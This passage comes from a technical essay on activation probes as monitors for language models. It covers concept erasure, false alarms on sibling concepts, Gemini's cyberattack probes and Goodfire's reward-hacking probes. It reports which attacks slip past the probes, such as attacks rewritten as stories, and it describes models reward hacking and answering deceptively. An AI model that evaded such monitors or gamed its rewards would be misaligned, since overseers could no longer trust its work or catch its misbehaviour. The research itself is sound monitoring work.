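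LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), published by Nora Belrose and colleagues in 2023, needs only one pass. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then finds the direction in which the averages of the groups with and without the neighbour differ. It removes that direction and reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no attribute, it deletes at most one direction. Afterwards the two groups have the same average activation, so no linear predictor of the neighbour can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess. Among linear edits with this property, LEACE changes the activations least.

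The guarantee holds only for the data used to compute the edit. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a fully fitted logistic regression for the neighbouring concept has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on that data by construction. Builders have to test on new examples to find out whether the erasure worked.

A more serious problem is that removing a neighbour correlated with the target can make the probe respond to the neighbour in the opposite direction. He and colleagues studied this in chest X-rays, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as the target and the chest tube used to treat it as the neighbour. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. A score that rises with pneumothorax should therefore be higher on average for images with a tube. LEACE makes the two averages equal, so the tube must lower the score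 among patients with the same diagnosis.

If the score separates the diagnoses equally well with and without a tube, their formula gives the size of this effect as 0.88 − 0.11 = 0.77 of the gap between diagnoses, which is a sensitivity of −0.77 in Klein's measure. Klein and colleagues prove that when target and neighbour are correlated, no edit can equalise the neighbour's groups both overall and within each class of the target while keeping a linear signal for the target. This also applies to SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that preserves the target's covariance with the activations.

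Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the neighbour's average effect separately within positives and negatives, but leaves the overall correlation in place. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear probes had lost under LEACE. Among X-rays with the same diagnosis, the amount of information about the tube that remained was within a preset margin of the amount LEACE left. In tests on 85 pairs of face-photograph attributes, the benefit was concentrated in strongly correlated pairs. All of these tests used image models, but the proof applies to vectors from any source.

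Linear erasure can leave traces of a concept that a nonlinear classifier could still find. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tries to remove those too. After this erasure on biographies, three kinds of nonlinear classifier identified gender only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points more often than always guessing the more common gender would, and they identified profession 73% to 75% of the time. A linear probe cannot detect a purely nonlinear trace, so this stronger erasure matters mainly to people using nonlinear probes.

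### Erasing a superclass

Ecology and invasive species are correlated by definition, so erasing ecology needs care. The two labels are identical in the original collection, so running LEACE on that collection to remove ecology would give the positives and negatives the same average activation, and a linear probe couldn't learn to separate them.

Adding siblings helps less than one might expect. With equal numbers of positives, siblings and unrelated passages, the ecology passages now average 6u + v, because half of them are about invasive species, so the direction that LEACE removes includes some of the target. After the edit, ecology passages and unrelated passages have the same average under any linear score. If positives still score above siblings, the average unrelated passage falls exactly halfway between them, and a threshold placed there fires on half of all football reports.

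The builders can avoid this by estimating the ecology direction from negatives alone, comparing siblings with unrelated passages. Neither contains the target, so the difference is 6u. Klein's erased probes also used differences within each class. He and colleagues assume that all four combinations of target and neighbour occur, so their results don't directly cover this case, but the subtraction works without positives outside ecology.

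Removing *u* leaves a probe that reads *v*, with the same 16% error rates as training on siblings alone. Erasure does slightly worse when *u* and *v* are not at right angles, because deleting *u* also deletes part of *v*. At 60 degrees, its AUROC against siblings falls to 0.89, compared with 0.92 for training on siblings. Since both approaches need labelled siblings, there's little reason to prefer erasure for a strict superclass. Erasure is more useful when several probes share one set of activations and should all ignore the same neighbour.

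When a method erases in steps, researchers also have to choose how much to erase. *MANCE* (2026) compares erasers under a fixed limit on how much they may reduce accuracy on a separate control concept. For the ecology example, the natural control is the ability to tell invasive species from siblings.

Builders can sometimes estimate a neighbouring concept's direction without naming the concept. *Probing the Probes* learned a direction from each image probe's false positives and removed it from the probe. For most probes, images optimised to activate the remaining direction tended to show the target concept more clearly, though this was judged only by eye.

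### Gemini's cyberattack probes

The Gemini probes are evidence from a system in use, although Google DeepMind produced all the figures itself. Security experts collected and labelled harmless requests that superficially resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Kramár and colleagues put these "hard negatives" in both the training and test data, with different prompts in each. They did the same with conversations about security that run for several turns without becoming malicious.

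The next table compares a linear probe averaged over all tokens with the design they selected, which takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify the same requests.

| Test prompts | Similar prompts in probe training? | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | | |
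| Ordinary coding requests | Yes | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security requests | Yes | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | Yes | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Very long coding requests | No | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| *Missed attacks* | | | | |
| Short attacks | Yes | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns | Yes | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | No | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
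| Known jailbreaks | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | No | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Even with hard negatives in training, both probes fired on harmless security requests about ten times as often as on ordinary coding requests. Flash, which had no such training, did worse on the security requests than either probe, so they are probably hard to classify. The table doesn't show how much the hard negatives helped, because all the probes were trained with them. The security requests were also of kinds the probes had seen in training, so their false-alarm rates don't measure how often the probes would fire on a neighbouring concept held out of training entirely.

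The selected probe performed well in two unseen settings, long prompts and known jailbreaks (standard tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), but it missed 42.5% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. The linear probe failed on long prompts because an attack of a few sentences barely changes an average over 900,000 tokens, a problem that has little to do with neighbouring concepts.

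Kramár and colleagues warn that many of their results have wide error bars. Nearly all the reported rates for harmless security requests are multiples of 1/149, which suggests that the test set had about 149 prompts. The difference between 11.4% and 6.7% would then be seven prompts.

### Adding a language model as a second check

Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with a language model, using the probe's result when its score was very low or very high and sending the remaining cases to the language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were again wide. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, likewise found that probes work well as the first stage of a jailbreak detector.

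A second check can correct a probe's errors on a neighbouring concept only if those cases are sent to it. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes a probe that flagged "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes, presumably because of the word "emergency". The system in that paper also uses a language model to check cases where the probe is uncertain. But the invasive-species probe gave the average food web passage a probability above 99.9999%, so a system that checks only uncertain cases would accept that false alarm. Checking every alarm could catch it.

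### Goodfire's reward-hacking monitors

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, which is when a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the task, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, computed the direction as the difference of means on simple synthetic code examples. It reports that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when reading the agent's written reasoning.

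Goodfire measured reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks. These figures estimate how common the behaviour is, not how accurate the probes are. Where 96% of attempts involve hacking, a monitor that flagged every attempt would be right 96% of the time, so a false-positive rate on honest attempts would be much more informative than accuracy.

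Goodfire checked that the direction was not a spurious correlation by looking for the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another was about an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. This is good evidence that the direction is not specific to code. But both texts only discuss gaming a measure, while the monitor is supposed to detect a model doing it. Suitable hard negatives would include an agent that warns its user that a test is easy to cheat and then solves the task honestly, or one that fixes a loophole in a grading script.

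## Whether the fault lies in the probe, the test or the model

The constructed invasive-species probe fires on 99.4% of siblings, but retraining it makes sense only if the probe is at fault. The fault could also lie in the test, either because the probe will rarely be run on such passages or because readers disagree about the labels. Or it could lie in the model, which may not represent invasive species separately from the rest of ecology.

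### Is the test unfair?

Test builders choose adversarial examples because they are hard, so error rates on them don't reliably predict error rates in use. Suppose the probe screens a million passages, of which 10,000 are about invasive species and only 100 are about sibling concepts such as food webs. It finds nearly all the positives and raises about 870 false alarms, 99 of them on siblings, so about 92% of its alarms are correct. On this text, it is much better than the probe retrained with siblings as its only negatives, which fires on 16% of unrelated passages.

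The rarity of siblings is a good argument that the probe works on that stream, but it has no bearing on whether the score measures invasive species, because that depends on what makes the score change.

Even the first claim holds only while sibling concepts are rare, and people tend to install a monitor where its subject comes up, so its siblings are likely to come up there too. In the earlier example of an ecology magazine, only about 5% of this probe's alarms were correct.

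### Are the labels disputable?

One made-up example is "Honeybees, which settlers brought from Europe, pollinate the almond orchards of California." Pollination is a sibling, so the builders might label the passage negative. But people did move the bees outside their native range, and a reader who thinks honeybees crowd out native bees could label it positive. A middling score may be right. A test of such passages would mostly measure the labellers' choices.

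Most siblings are not like this, though. Owls that eat voles are not an invasive species under any reasonable definition. If 10% of the siblings really are positives and the probe correctly fires on all of them, it must still fire on 99.3% of the others. The objection is more serious for a better probe. If a probe fires on 16% of siblings, the same labelling mistake could account for 10 percentage points of that, and the rate on true siblings could be as low as 7%.

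Disputed passages can be useful if several readers label each one. A probe for invasive species should give higher scores to passages that more readers call invasive, and it should score the honeybees about the same as the owls. Where readers disagree because they use different definitions, such as whether an invader has to do harm, the builders can test the probe under each definition. If it fails under all of them, the dispute doesn't explain the failure.

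### Does the model separate the two concepts?

The fault can lie in the model. A small model may never have learned where cane toads come from. Its activations for toads in Queensland and toads in Peru might then differ only in the location they encode, and no training method could produce a probe for invasive species from them.

Models do seem to differ in this way. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, applied one procedure to 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained difference-of-means probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using one kind of error at a time, and tested each probe on 40 sets of sentences. A test succeeded if the probe did significantly better than probes trained on shuffled labels, by at least 5%. With activations from the end of the sentence, 7.8% of the tests succeeded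 for the smallest model and 94.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. The sentences and the method were the same, so the difference must come from the models. The small model may still hold the information in a form that this kind of probe can't detect.

The other possibility is that the model separates the concepts but the probe does not. In the worked example, the direction *v* distinguishes invaders from siblings, but the original probe gives more weight to ecology. Klein found something similar in real activations. On Qwen, removing gender's direction before fitting the logistic regression for surgeons and nurses lowered its sensitivity to gender from 0.22 to 0.07 and left the AUROC almost unchanged. So the activations held information about profession that depended much less on gender, and ordinary training had not isolated it.

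*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that low probe accuracy can mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough. False alarms on sibling concepts are even weaker evidence that the information is absent, because nobody trained the original probe to reject them.

### Telling a missing representation from a missed one

To tell these two possibilities apart, the builders should give new probes every chance to succeed:

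1. Train a linear probe on the target against siblings, leaving out unrelated passages. Include pairs such as cane toads in Queensland and in Peru, so that species names don't give the answer away.
2. Test it on siblings and invaders that were absent from the training data.
3. Repeat this at several layers, using the last token as well as the average over tokens.
4. Train a small neural network on the same activations, in case the information is there but not in linear form.
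5. Run the same steps on a copy of the model with random weights.

The last step matters because a probe can partly succeed from the words alone. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), linear probes had a median accuracy of 65% or 80% on an untrained model, depending on which activations they used, and at least 99.8% on trained versions of the model.

| Result on unseen siblings | What it supports | What it leaves open |
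|---|---|---|
| The linear probe succeeds, and does much better than on random weights | The model separates the concepts, and the original probe missed it | Siblings that nobody has tried |
| Only the neural network succeeds | The activations contain the necessary information | Whether the model combines that information or the neural network does |
| Both fail, though they reject the siblings used in training | The probes learned what sets those particular siblings apart | Whether training on more varied siblings would help |
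| Both fail, even on the siblings used in training | The model may have no separate representation | Other layers, tokens and kinds of probe, and larger training sets |

Two animals illustrate the ambiguity about the neural network. Grey squirrels are native to Ohio and invasive in Britain, while starlings are native to Britain and invasive in Ohio. Suppose an activation encodes the animal and the place separately, but not whether the animal is native to the place. A linear score is then one number for the animal plus another for the place. The scores for the two invasive combinations add up to the same total as the scores for the two native ones, because each pair includes both animals and both places. So the invasive combinations can't both score above the threshold while the native ones both score below it.

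A small neural network used as a probe could compute the mismatch itself, so classifying all four combinations correctly wouldn't show that the model had already computed it. A linear probe that succeeds is much better evidence, because it can't combine the animal and the place in this way.

Failure at every layer doesn't prove that the model lacks the representation, partly because the training set may be too small. In the worked example, with 4,096 entries per activation, the best possible AUROC against siblings is 0.92. A difference-of-means probe trained on a hundred invasive-species passages and a hundred siblings would reach only about 0.62. It would reach 0.79 with a thousand of each and 0.90 with ten thousand. If the score is still rising as the builders add data, they can't yet conclude that the fault lies in the model.

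It also helps to ask the model. If it answers that cane toads are invasive in Queensland but not in Peru, it has the relevant knowledge. But it might retrieve that knowledge only when asked, in which case the knowledge would be absent from its activations when it merely reads a passage.

Linear probes stayed near chance on five PoolBench concepts. Agarwal also tried a small neural network on these concepts, and it did worse, sometimes slightly and sometimes considerably. Agarwal concludes that the concepts are "representation-limited", meaning that the models' activations don't contain them in any usable form.

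That conclusion is too strong. The negatives are positives rewritten without the words that mark the concept (presumably words like "because" for causation), so the activations at those words should differ. The comparison averaged activations over 300 to 500 tokens, which may have diluted the difference at the few that changed. The paper also contradicts itself by listing two of the five concepts among those where the neural network did better. Probing individual tokens would be a fairer test.

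### Separating siblings in controlled sentences

Linear probes can separate siblings very well in clean data. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (ACL, July 2026) used generated sentences to train a probe on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B for each value of each concept, such as "science" or "fantasy" for domain. Science and fantasy are siblings in the sense used here, and each probe's negatives included examples of its siblings.

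When the concepts were uncorrelated, each probe detected its own value almost perfectly and performed close to chance on the values of other concepts. A second set of probes, trained on the last layer, scored below chance on sibling values. This is the right result, because a science probe graded as a fantasy detector fires on science sentences and misses the fantasy ones.

The researchers then made science sentences more likely to have positive sentiment in the training data. On uncorrelated test data, the probes' scores followed the labels about equally well for training correlations up to 0.5, but much less well from 0.9. The paper suggests that with the best methods, correlated concepts may not matter unless the correlation is nearly perfect.

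Klein's results are less reassuring. There the training correlation was 0.8 (the two concepts agreed in 90% of examples), and some of the most accurate probes had sensitivities above 0.5. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. *From Isolation to Entanglement* reports the correlation between score and label. If the target T and the neighbour N are independent and equally common, the noise-free score T + αN has a correlation with T of

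1 / √(1 + α²)

For α = 0.3, this is 0.96. A probe's score could therefore move almost a third of the way between the classes when only the neighbouring concept changes, and its correlation with the target would hardly drop.

The sentences also come from a small grammar with a fixed vocabulary, so "science" may be much easier to separate from "fantasy" than "invasive species" is from "food webs". The experiment shows that linear probes can reject sibling concepts when the training data includes examples of those siblings, at least for simple concepts.

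### Probes that transfer between kinds of error

Li and Kim tested their probes on kinds of grammatical error absent from the training data. Excluding tests on the kind of error used in training lowered the success rate at the end of the sentence by only about 2% on average. The probes therefore seem to detect ungrammaticality in general. They were still more accurate on the kind of error they were trained on, by 6.6% at the end of the sentence and by 14.0% at the word where the error becomes clear.

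Ungrammatical sentences also tend to be improbable, so Li and Kim trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. No model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 percentage points. Li and Kim also tested the grammar probes on other properties, such as whether a sentence is plausible or true. The probes succeeded in 11% of those tests and 56% of the tests on grammar. Removing the directions for these other properties from the probes barely changed how well they detected errors.

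The transfer is a success if the goal is a probe for grammaticality, but it would be a failure if the goal were a probe for agreement errors alone ("these dogs likes to jump"), because the probe also fires on other grammatical errors. The training negatives were all correct sentences, just as the invasive-species probe's negatives were all unrelated to ecology. Finding out whether the models represent agreement errors separately would require training a probe to distinguish them from other errors.

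Some kinds of error went undetected in every model. Li and Kim accept that the models might represent these errors in a way their probes can't find. They used only the last layer and the difference of means, so much of the procedure above is untried. For some kinds of error, comparing the probabilities the model gave to the correct and incorrect sentences worked better than the probes, so at least in those cases the model was probably not the main problem.

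### Do concepts correspond to directions?

A linear probe can succeed only if some direction in the model's activations separates the target concept from everything else. Many researchers go further and treat directions as the units in which a model represents concepts. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) argues against building on that assumption. Its evidence comes from steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output.

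In one experiment, Hewitt found a vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on the vector's length. If a direction stood for one concept, a longer vector should have produced more of that concept. In another experiment, two vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

Hewitt searched for vectors with these odd properties, so one could object that a difference of means might behave better. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are no more natural than vectors found by optimisation, and invites critics to define "natural" precisely. The challenge is fair, but the experiments show only that some directions behave this way. Hewitt grants that others may be truly linear and that linear probes work well.

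Given the note, a failed linear probe is not enough to conclude that the model lacks the concept. A successful probe is also weaker evidence that the model itself uses *w* as its direction for invasive species. The note is not evidence that the invasive-species probe must fail.

Two other studies suggest the same thing, both using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a combination of a few learned features. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used one to break down steering vectors for 950 concepts. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, although the autoencoder could partly explain the low rate.

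In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, most features responded to only one concept, yet steering with them often changed several. The effect on the intended value averaged only 0.25 to 0.84 times the combined effect on the values of other concepts. The researchers steered with autoencoder features, so it is unclear whether the directions of their near-perfect probes would have done better.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

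A neighbour test can't show whether the model uses the information. The test changes the text and records the probe's score, but it doesn't change the activation to see how the model's output responds. If two networks were identical up to the probe's layer and only one used the direction *w* after that, the probe would give the same scores in both and so get the same result on every neighbour test.

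In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues, a probe that had already passed a neighbour test by working on negated statements as well as affirmative ones. When Gemma-2-9B-Instruct was told to answer deceptively, the probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the whole direction from the activations changed the model's "True" or "False" answer for 18% of statements. The model therefore uses the direction to some extent, though most answers stayed the same.

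They then used a sparse autoencoder to find out which parts of the direction mattered. They ranked its 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

| What Tiwari and colleagues removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% |
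| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The features most aligned with the probe changed its score about three times as much as the features on both lists, but changed fewer answers. A probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to what the model uses. In a separate run on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", so removing these features did not make the model more honest. The study covers one model, one layer and one task.

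Other studies have found similar gaps between what a probe can read and what the model uses. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), removing the parts of a network that affected only the probe made the probe's score collapse, but left every output unchanged in three of four settings. Removing the parts that affected only the output changed the output every time and barely moved the probe's score. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe could read a conversation partner's expertise at layer 8, but the model began to use that information only near layer 36. That result comes from one model and 28 base conversations.

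A probe can also fail a neighbour test while reading something the model uses. Removing the direction of the original invasive-species probe might greatly change what the model writes about cane toads, because the direction mostly represents ecology, which the model presumably needs to write about toads. That change would show that the model uses the direction, but the probe would still fire on owls and voles.
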